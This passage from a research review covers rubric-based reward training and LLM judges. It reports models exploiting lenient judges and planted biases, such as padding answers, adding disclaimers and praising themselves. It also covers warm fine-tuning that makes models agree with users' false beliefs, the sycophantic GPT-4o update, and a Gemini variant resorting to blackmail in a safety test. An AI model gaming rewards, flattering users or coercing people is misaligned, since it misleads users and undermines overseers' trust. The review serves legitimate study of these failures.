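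With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points for versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge.

The rate can rise even if the model exploits the judge no more than before. Suppose the judge is inconsistent and wrongly gives 30 new credits at every check. If the model also learns to meet 47 more criteria properly, the rate is 39%. If learning then slows and the model properly meets only 16 more, the rate rises to 65%, although the number of wrong credits is still 30.

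Other evidence suggests that quality did suffer. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, and GPT-4.1 did the grading here. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge scored 0.319 at step 350 and still scored 0.316 at step 450.

Mahmoud and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 explain the training judge's errors in 53,447 cases across the four runs. In 36% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement, such as two symptoms where the criterion asked for three. In 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported. In the remaining 29%, it accepted something close to the requirement, such as the right topic without the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the proportions of each type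 were nearly the same for both judges.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

Quality fell even with accurate grading. For the medical run with the strong judge, the three panel models compared the trained model's answers with the original's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when using the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, with changes calculated before rounding.

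| Quality | Original | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The trained model's answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, which explains the low rating for conciseness.

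The panel wasn't neutral even without the rubric. Its prompt named the first five qualities in the table and included instructions to count false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The last instruction is sensible for medical advice, but it makes the panel more likely to prefer the original model. Some users might accept a longer answer if it were more complete, but the fall in correctness is harder to excuse.

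The size of the loss also depends on the judge and the prompts. Across the four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. On HealthBench prompts, the medical model trained with the strong judge lost only 0.24 points.

### What the rubrics leave out

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly reward answers for including specific content. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts into two broad types. Presence criteria, which reward an answer for including something, carry 90.2% of the weight, and absence criteria, which penalise faults such as false statements, carry 8.6%. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should include, but not every way it could be wrong, rambling or misleading.

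| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| No prohibited content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| No factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

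The largest gain was for safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing more medicine. Together, the presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

This pattern fits the explanation but is only correlational. The researchers didn't train a model on rubrics with more weight on faults, so they can't show that its answers would have stayed accurate. They did compare answers to the same prompt at different stages of training. Answers that met more presence criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20). But the number of presence criteria met had almost no correlation with the share of claims that were incorrect (−0.01), so the extra errors seem to come from making more claims rather than less reliable ones.

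The reference is also a panel of models rather than doctors and scientists. Measured against human experts' verdicts, GPT-4o mini's macro-F1 was only about four points below the panel's in medicine and six in science, so we can't assume the weak judge is wrong whenever the two disagree. The experts also judged answers from GPT-4 models, which hadn't been trained on these rubrics, so the panel could be less accurate on answers from models that had. Mahmoud and colleagues did each run only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

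### Changing how the points are added

A rubric score is usually a weighted sum, so an answer can make up for one serious omission with several minor merits. Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. An answer that omits an urgent referral but meets the other nine scores 0.9. If the referral belongs to a group of three criteria that earn points only when an answer meets all three, the same answer scores 0.7.

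*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether this matters by changing the sum while keeping the wording of the criteria the same. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, with three runs for each version of the reward. They then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro grading both. Coverage is the score on each prompt's own detailed rubric. Appropriateness is the score on broader physician-written criteria that the model never trained on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly.

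| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that an answer must meet in full | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric (rewritten groups with penalties) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum improved coverage but cut appropriateness by more than half. When the prompt was only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shortening the answers hardly helped, but grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss.

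Having the judge read the whole rubric and give a single score recovered slightly more. This somewhat weakens the case for rubric-based rewards, since their main advantage is supposed to be separate verdicts on each criterion.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers to see what would change the reward. Under the weighted sum, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. A model could therefore omit that recommendation, mention one more medical term, and still earn a much higher reward.

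The weighted sum isn't the whole cause, since every reward in the table left appropriateness far below the untrained model's. In science, using groups or a single score without rewriting the criteria recovered at most 3.2 points.

Some kinds of task may not have this problem. On 200 prompts from each field, training with the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. Two judge models that saw no rubric also preferred the trained model's writing almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

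Ordinary fine-tuning also avoided the drop in appropriateness in medicine. Qwen3-4B was trained on example answers released with the same prompts. It scored 66.3 for appropriateness, above the untrained model, and gained about as much coverage as with ProRubric, but it lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In an ordinary run, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases a model has exploited. Wang and colleagues made this visible by planting one bias at a time:

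reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bias

The bias term is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, reassuring phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for medicine.

They say hacking starts at the first step where the reward has clearly moved away from the ordinary score and the feature has become common among the top-scoring answers. Two of the eight runs never reached that point, perhaps because the feature was rare in answers to those prompts. The table shows the other six.

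| Prompts | Rewarded feature | Hacking starts at step | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Reassuring phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medicine | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Medicine | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a good answer contains the feature, divided by the odds that a bad one does. If 30% of good answers and 20% of bad ones contain it, the ratio is (0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8), or about 1.7.

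For each set of prompts, a higher ratio goes with an earlier start. Wang and colleagues think this happens because training on good answers reinforces everything in them. If good medical answers often end with a reassuring phrase, the model will use such phrases more, and each one also earns the bonus. If self-praise appears mostly in bad answers, the ordinary score discourages it, and the model takes longer to use it often enough for the bonus to matter.

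With only six cases, this account is plausible but not established. The highest ratios are also close to 1, which means almost no association with quality. The results are stronger evidence that models are slow to pick up features of bad answers than that they are quick to pick up features of good ones.

Once hacking started, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the fixed format, which Qwen3-4B produced only 66% of the time even when told to use it, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

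The next table shows the cost on a benchmark for each set of prompts. IFBench tests instruction-following.

| Reward used in training | IFBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Ordinary score only | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for particular words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for fixed format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for reassuring phrases | – | 43.2 |

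Self-praise took longest to appear but did the most damage, leaving both models worse than before training. A general benchmark might not have revealed this damage. On Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares answers, the self-praising model trained on instructions scored 10.5, higher than the 8.5 for the model trained on the ordinary score.

### Knowing when to stop

A stronger judge reduces exploitation, but it can be expensive to use on every answer. A developer with a cheaper judge could instead stop training before quality falls, if there were a way to tell when that was about to happen. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge:

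1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have the model write ten answers to each of 300 prompts.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the model gives these answers when it has the rubric.
3. Calculate the same average for the same answers without the rubric.
4. Subtract the first average from the second.

If the averages are −0.8 with the rubric and −1.1 without it, the gap is −0.3. A later gap of −0.1 would mean that, without the rubric, the model has become more likely to write the kind of answer it writes with it.

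In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's score kept rising until almost the end. In the medical runs with the weak judge, stopping when the gap was closest to zero would have left the panel's score at most 0.13 points below its peak, on a scale of 0 to 100. Stopping at the weak judge's highest score would have left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below.

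The gap measures how closely the model follows the rubric, so it can't show whether the rubric itself is faulty. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap was still improving near the end of training, yet the panel preferred the original model when it judged without the rubric.

Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could find the start of hacking from the training logs. The agent, which could not see the planted bonus, compared early answers with late ones and looked for features that had become more common. Its best version was off by an average of 20 steps over the six runs, mostly because of an 82-step error on the fixed format. A simpler monitor that looked at samples from individual steps without comparing them missed the hacking in three runs. These figures don't measure false alarms, because all six runs contained hacking.

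In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) raised a model's reward by rewriting its instructions instead of changing its weights. When the new instructions caused frequent hacking, they often described the exploit explicitly, which made it easier to find. Deleting those lines reduced the hacking and improved the model's score on what the researchers actually wanted.

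Some exploits don't involve a judge's opinion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic optimiser that was supposed to improve a judge's instructions but replaced the whole rubric with placeholder text. The judge stopped giving ratings, so the software filled in a default of 3 out of 5. The measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 because 3 was closer to the human average. A simple check for missing ratings would have caught this.

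### Penalties and random omissions

If rubrics mostly ignore faults, an obvious remedy is to penalise them, but there is little evidence so far that this works. In ProRubric, the version with rewritten groups, an answer loses a group's points if it has a specified fault, such as delaying urgent care. Adding a needless high-risk test to an answer lowered the ProRubric reward by 5.8 points but raised the ordinary weighted sum by 0.3. After training, however, the version without these conditions scored only 2.3 points lower for appropriateness, and the runs varied enough that this could be chance.

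In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) keep the criteria as they are but ignore a random share of them at each training step. They score all the answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the scores stay comparable. A model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary just to satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" earns credit for it only some of the time.

They trained models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and checked them with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much. The table shows Claude's scores for Qwen3-8B on prompts from outside the training data. "Late" is the average over steps 400 to 600.

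| Criteria ignored at each step | Medicine: best | Medicine: late | Science: best | Science: late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the late scores with dropout are still about ten points below the best score without it. Stopping at the right time would therefore help more than dropout, but stopping late lowers scores less when dropout is used.

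In medicine, ignoring 60% of the criteria gave a slightly lower late score than ignoring none. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate a group's answers, also did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged, with a late score of 27.0. Yang and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrates training on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout. If two criteria measure the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, both are missing only 25% of the time. Dropping them together as one block raises this to 50%, and improved late scores in both fields at every model size. There was only one run per setting, but the consistency is encouraging.

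### Repairing rubrics before training

Developers can also look for weaknesses in a rubric before using it. *Rubric Armor*, by Yang and colleagues, does this automatically:

1. A model writes an answer that is meant to meet every criterion despite a serious fault.
2. One judge confirms that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the fault is real and serious.
3. A model revises the rubric so that the answer loses points.
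4. A reviewer model checks that the new criteria detect the fault and that the valid old ones survive.

This continues for up to seven rounds, or until three in a row produce no accepted change. On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain didn't come from making the rubrics longer. Accuracy was only 71.7% when a model described possible faults without writing out the faulty answers.

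The researchers then used the rubrics to train three models on 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style, which suggests that the models weren't just learning to write longer answers. The main results are only indirect evidence that repair prevents hacking, because they compare finished models rather than tracking quality during training.

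Criteria repaired before training may also miss tricks that the model learns later. *MetaRubric* (2026) therefore revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original requirements.

Good rubrics are particularly hard to write for questions without a supported answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) had models write rubrics for tasks that call for a firm conclusion the evidence can't support. One task asks for the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents supplied contain no prevention trials. A rubric by Claude Sonnet gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%", treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer giving that figure scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer saying the documents don't support an estimate scored 36.

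The researchers had Claude Opus 5 write answers designed to exploit each rubric. They counted a rubric as exploited if an unsupported answer scored at least as high as the honest one. Across 150 tasks, Claude exploited 8% to 26% of rubrics, depending on which of 11 models had written them. On 45 harder tasks, chosen because earlier rubrics had failed on them, it exploited 36% to 98%. On those same 45 tasks, it never exploited rubrics based on a precise statement of what the evidence allows, so better criteria can help.

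Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence was less effective. On the harder tasks, the share of exploited rubrics fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and only before correcting for the number of comparisons.

Qin and colleagues also found that the result depends heavily on which model classifies answers as unsupported. For the same 45 rubrics and answers, the rate was 33% with Claude Opus 5, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol.

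## How do the criteria change the way a model behaves?

A rubric rewards many qualities at once, so it is hard to tell which criterion changed the model. A cleaner experiment is to rewrite ordinary training answers to have more of one quality, train a model on them, and measure how its other behaviour changes. The best-known experiment of this kind made the answers warmer. Warmth isn't one of the six MT-Bench criteria, but the approach resembles Evol Quality, and raters who want helpful answers may well prefer warm ones.

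### Warmer answers

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) used 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, containing 3,667 answers. GPT-4o rewrote each answer to sound warmer, under instructions to keep its meaning and facts the same. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o.

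All five made more mistakes afterwards. The table shows how much the error rate rose on four sets of questions with checkable answers.

| Test | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exam questions) | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 8.4 |
| Disinfo (conspiracy theories) | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The average rise was 7.43 points in a regression that accounts for differences between tasks and models. The paper's abstract reports a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than any of the four averages and presumably applies to particular models and conditions.

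Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence about the user to each question. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference.

Warm models were also more sycophantic. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 11 percentage points higher than the originals', and 12.1 points higher when the user also expressed an emotion. In one example, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one sympathises and agrees.

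Several checks support warmth as the cause:

- **General ability:** Scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, hardly changed, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU.
- **Length:** The warm models' answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877, and shorter answers contained slightly more errors. Adjusting for length only reduces the effect from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
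- **Fine-tuning itself:** The researchers trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the answers rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and neutral. Depending on the condition, errors rose by up to 3 points or fell by up to 13. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm ones throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.
- **Prompting:** Simply instructing the models to be warm had a similar effect, but a smaller and less consistent one.

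In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, the July 2025 preprint of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) ran the cold comparison on only two models and found significant differences in about 90% of conditions. Later adding GPT-4o made the result somewhat weaker.

### Is it the warmth or the fine-tuning?

Cold answers aren't a neutral comparison, because direct, concise answers might improve accuracy and so hide damage from the fine-tuning. Training on the original, unrewritten answers would be a better control.

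In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did this with three models of about 8 billion parameters and 15,870 conversations from the same kind of source. They trained each model on the original answers, on warm versions, and on versions whose tone suited the topic. The table averages the results over the three models. CounselBench is a set of mental-health questions, and GPT-4o rated the empathy of the replies.

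| Test | Before training | Original answers | Warm answers | Tone suited to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (% correct) | 76.3 | 69.3 | 70.7 | 71.3 |
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 56.3 | 49.3 | 49.7 | 48.3 |
| MedQA (% correct) | 64.3 | 59.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 |
| CounselBench (average rating) | 3.66 | 3.16 | 4.26 | 3.28 |

Accuracy fell by about 5 to 7 points whether or not the answers were warm. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to the mismatch between long conversations in training and single questions in the tests. Only the warm answers raised the empathy rating, which they were meant to do.

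This contradicts the *Nature* paper's conclusion, at least for small models. But the cold comparison used models with 32 billion parameters or more, which fine-tuning may harm less. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, only the smallest model lost general knowledge. Shi and colleagues also used about ten times as many conversations, and they didn't test these models with sad users, with whom the warm models had done worst. Nobody has trained the larger models on the original answers and tested them under those conditions, so it is unclear how much of the 7.43 points is due to warmth.

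The two groups also disagree about how to measure warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues used an automatic score based on whether a text is more likely to follow words like "My friend said" or "The stranger said". When Shi and colleagues asked people which of two answers was more empathetic, the score matched the people's choices only 31% of the time, less often than random guessing would. But the score was designed to measure warmth, not empathy, and people in the *Nature* study confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

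### More detail than the model knows

Training on detailed answers can teach a model to make things up, even if every detail in the training data is correct. Suppose a model's earlier training data contained almost nothing about a minor actress, and a new training answer lists her films with their dates. The model may not retain the dates, but it can learn that a biography should have a list of films and dates. It then produces a plausible but mostly invented list when asked about another obscure actress.

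*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested how training on different kinds of biography affects a model's factual accuracy. It measured accuracy with FActScore, the percentage of a text's individual claims that are correct. Llama 2 7B scored 39.1 when it wrote from memory and 55.4 when it could look things up. The researchers then trained the model on each kind of biography, using either fine-tuning or DPO.

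| Training of Llama 2 7B | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Fine-tuning on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuning on looked-up biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO: more accurate over less accurate, both from memory | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO: looked-up over from memory | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate of the two sets of biographies produced a less accurate model, so a developer who rated the sets for accuracy or detail would have chosen the worse one. The effect was small with fine-tuning but large with DPO, which cut the score to 23.5.

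Lin and colleagues then trained Llama 2 70B to follow instructions in general. They fine-tuned it on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers, then used DPO with the model's own ratings of how well answers followed the instructions. The table shows the number of claims per biography and the win rate against the model trained with both of these standard steps.

| Training of Llama 2 70B | Correct claims | Wrong claims | AlpacaEval win rate |
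|---|---|---|---|
| None (five examples in the prompt) | 15.3 | 13.5 | – |
| Human-written answers | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Human-written answers, then standard DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| FLAME | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Standard DPO made the model much more helpful by AlpacaEval's measure, and it made the model's biographies longer. But on average, each biography gained 8.2 wrong claims and only 3.5 correct ones. Biographies may be an especially hard case, because on the factual questions in AlpacaEval the share of correct claims rose slightly, from 38.6% to 41.6%.

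For instructions that need factual answers, Lin and colleagues' remedy, FLAME, replaces the human-written answers with the model's own and adds DPO pairs in which the preferred answer is the more accurate one. The resulting model was about as helpful as the standard one and made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones. It tended to write less about obscure people.

Later work supports the main finding. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that training on text a model had generated and judged to be true worked better than training on verified facts, and that the improvement transferred across three domains. According to *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), training on unfamiliar facts leads to more invented answers, even on unrelated tasks. When all the training data about one type of fact is new to the model, even a small amount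 does noticeable harm.

A habit of guessing may be only part of why models hallucinate after fine-tuning on new facts. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) argues that new facts interfere with similar ones the model has already stored. Interference would make the model get things wrong that it used to know, whereas a habit of guessing would mainly affect things it never knew. In the paper, keeping the model's predictions close to what they were before fine-tuning reduces these errors while still letting it learn the new facts. If it doesn't need to learn them, freezing part of the model also reduces the errors.

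Developers can also change the answers. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) aligns real instruction data with what the base model has already learned, which reduced invented claims while largely preserving general ability. Asking ChatGPT to make an answer deeper or more detailed does nearly the opposite, because it can add a fact that ChatGPT has learned but a smaller model hasn't. A quality scorer that is given only the text can't detect this mismatch. None of these experiments directly tested Evol Quality's rewriting prompts.

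### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Helpfulness can also mean whatever users approve of. OpenAI tried rewarding user approval in an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. It finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, on 2 May 2025. It said the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy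 in check. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, which fits what Bharadwaj and colleagues found about flattery and LLM judges.

OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop it:

- **Automatic tests** of ability and behaviour generally looked good, but none of those required for a release measured sycophancy.
- **Trials with a small number of users** suggested that people liked the new model.
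- **Expert testers** said that something felt slightly off. Some were worried about the change in tone, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy.

OpenAI trusted the users over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision. Its user trials normally track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback the update had added as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval by agreeing would therefore do well in the trial too. Deita's evaluation on MT-Bench had a similar flaw.

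OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and says problems with a model's behaviour can now block a launch. Its account is an "early assessment" by the company responsible and includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how sycophantic the model would have been with the new reward alone, or without it.

### How sycophantic are current models?

Sycophancy was still common in September 2026. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a model play a user who argues, insists or appeals for sympathy over five messages. A judge model then decided whether the assistant had given in without good reason, flattered the user or otherwise let the user's wishes distort its answer. Eight leading models each failed between 26.2% (Grok 4.6) and 64.4% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios. In 94% of the failures, the problem appeared only after the first reply, so a single-question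 test would have missed most of them.

These percentages don't show how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke it. They built two versions of each scenario so that they could keep one that a DeepSeek model failed.

They also measured how often models failed to respond properly to the user's feelings, using 110 scenarios in which the assistant should acknowledge what the user is going through. With an ordinary prompt, seven of the eight models failed at most 5.5% of these. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced Gemini's sycophancy failures from 64.4% to 7.4%, but raised its failures to respond properly to feelings from 5.5% to 41.8%. A prompt that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth reduced sycophancy failures to 24.9%, with almost no failures to respond properly to feelings. The researchers had tuned this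 prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) covers more models in less depth. It tested 102 models from 17 companies on requests for advice, and all of them gave more arguments for the user's view than against it. This imbalance showed no upward trend over time. Some of the users were presumably right, so the imbalance isn't always a fault.

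Both studies test finished models, so they can't show which part of training is responsible. Pulipaka and colleagues also note that no fix during training has been established yet, since even carefully filtered data can produce a sycophantic model.

### Does imitation transfer only style?

Much fine-tuning data consists of answers from a stronger model, which also tend to get high ratings. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) argued that training on such answers mostly transfers style. The researchers fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers, and crowd workers rated the models' output as competitive with ChatGPT's. But more targeted tests showed that the models had closed little or none of the gap in ability, except on tasks well represented in the training data.

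Some later results support the 2023 conclusion. In the Deita comparison, for example, Llama 2 improved on MT-Bench but hardly at all on MMLU. But the exception for well-represented tasks has become more important. The long worked solutions in some of *OpenDataArena*'s best maths datasets give a model a method to imitate as well as a tone. The 2023 conclusion still seems right for small sets of general chat, but too pessimistic for large sets of worked solutions.

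Imitation can also transfer unintended habits. In an experiment described in Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), researchers fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo dataset, changing only which model had written the answers. When Gemini 3.1 Pro had written them, the fine-tuned model often doubted that the year was 2026, and it also resorted to blackmail in a contrived safety test. With the dataset's own answers, which came from two other models, it mostly did neither.

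The researchers then tried to stop the model from expressing doubts about the date. They identified 734 prompts where an answer mentioned a date. Deleting those examples had almost no effect, but replacing Gemini's answers with the dataset's own removed the behaviour. They found the same for blackmail when they deleted or replaced the answers to 540 prompts involving role-play.

This is a problem for developers who select data by rating, because a judge could give every bad example a low score and the model might still learn the behaviour from the examples that remain. The researchers can't yet explain how this happens. Their results are informal and come from one family of models. A third trait, negative emotion, depended little on who had written the answers.

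### Helpfulness and refusing harmful requests

A model trained to be helpful may also become worse at refusing harmful requests. When someone asks for help with a crime, a refusal is the right answer, but it looks unhelpful to a judge that only considers whether the user got what they wanted. Hosking and colleagues found that people also mark refusals down heavily. Selecting examples by such ratings would therefore leave few refusals to learn from. But a model trained on too many refusals may start refusing harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

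*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested how the tone of fine-tuning data affects safety. Ordinary warm data made models less safe. Data built around a less agreeable persona made them safer, but all the models tested sounded warmer than before, so a colder tone can't explain the improvement. Their MMLU scores fell modestly. One possible explanation is that models represent warmth and compliance similarly internally, so increasing one also increases the other, but the paper calls its evidence for this exploratory.

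In the *Nature* study, by contrast, the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. This may be because Ibrahim and colleagues made refusals one of six equally common types of training conversation, so that the models wouldn't learn to stop refusing. A developer could take the same precaution by setting a minimum share of refusals before ranking the rest of the data by helpfulness.

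Fine-tuning data seems to strongly affect the balance between refusing harmless requests and giving unsafe answers, at least in Gemini. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* compares the released versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Both kinds did each of these things at very similar rates, so reinforcement learning appears to have changed little. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of fine-tuning from that of pretraining, and the researchers don't claim that it applies to other companies' models.

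### Applying a criterion only where it fits

Some of the damage seems to come from applying one criterion to every example. Shi and colleagues tried to avoid this with a second, smaller dataset of 4,803 examples that resembled the tasks in their tests. In it, GPT-4o answered maths, logic and legal questions directly, medical and safety questions professionally, and requests for emotional support warmly. It answered firmly when a user might be seeking agreement. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o answer every prompt warmly.

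The clearest difference was on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it otherwise expresses. The three models averaged 49.7% before training, 34.7% after training on uniformly warm answers, and 51.7% after training on answers with a suitable tone. The suitable tone also beat uniform warmth for all three models in the larger experiment. But warm answers gave better results than the original ones in that experiment, so warmth doesn't always make a model less honest. The test also has only 125 questions.

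Training on firm answers reduced sycophancy slightly. On a test where the model has to choose between agreeing and disagreeing with a user's view, Llama resisted in 9.6% of cases, up from 3.7%, but it still agreed more than 90% of the time. Llama's score for writing code also fell from 43% to 32%, and Qwen's rate of safe responses fell from 93% to 85%.

FLAME's results also depend on which instructions its accuracy criterion is applied to. When Lin and colleagues added accuracy DPO pairs for every instruction, including requests for stories, the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%, while the FActScore for biographies rose by only about 2 points. Having the model first identify which instructions needed a factual answer avoided most of that loss in helpfulness.

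## Does selecting for creativity make a model more creative?

Creativity is the hardest of the six criteria to rate. According to *Creative Preference Optimization* (Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues, 2025), psychologists generally call something creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. A judge can assess an answer's value by reading that answer alone, but needs to know what others have written to tell whether it is new.

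A judge model has learned from a great deal of fiction, so it can recognise some clichés. But if it gets one answer at a time, it can't know that hundreds of other answers in the pool have the same plot. Here are six invented answers to "Write a story about a lighthouse keeper":

| Story | Plot | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | The keeper rescues a ship in a storm | 5 |
| B | The keeper rescues a ship in a storm | 5 |
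| C | The keeper rescues a ship in a storm | 5 |
| D | The keeper plays chess with a passing captain by lamp signals | 4 |
| E | The keeper secretly hopes the lamp will fail | 4 |
| F | The keeper eats breakfast, and the story breaks off | 2 |

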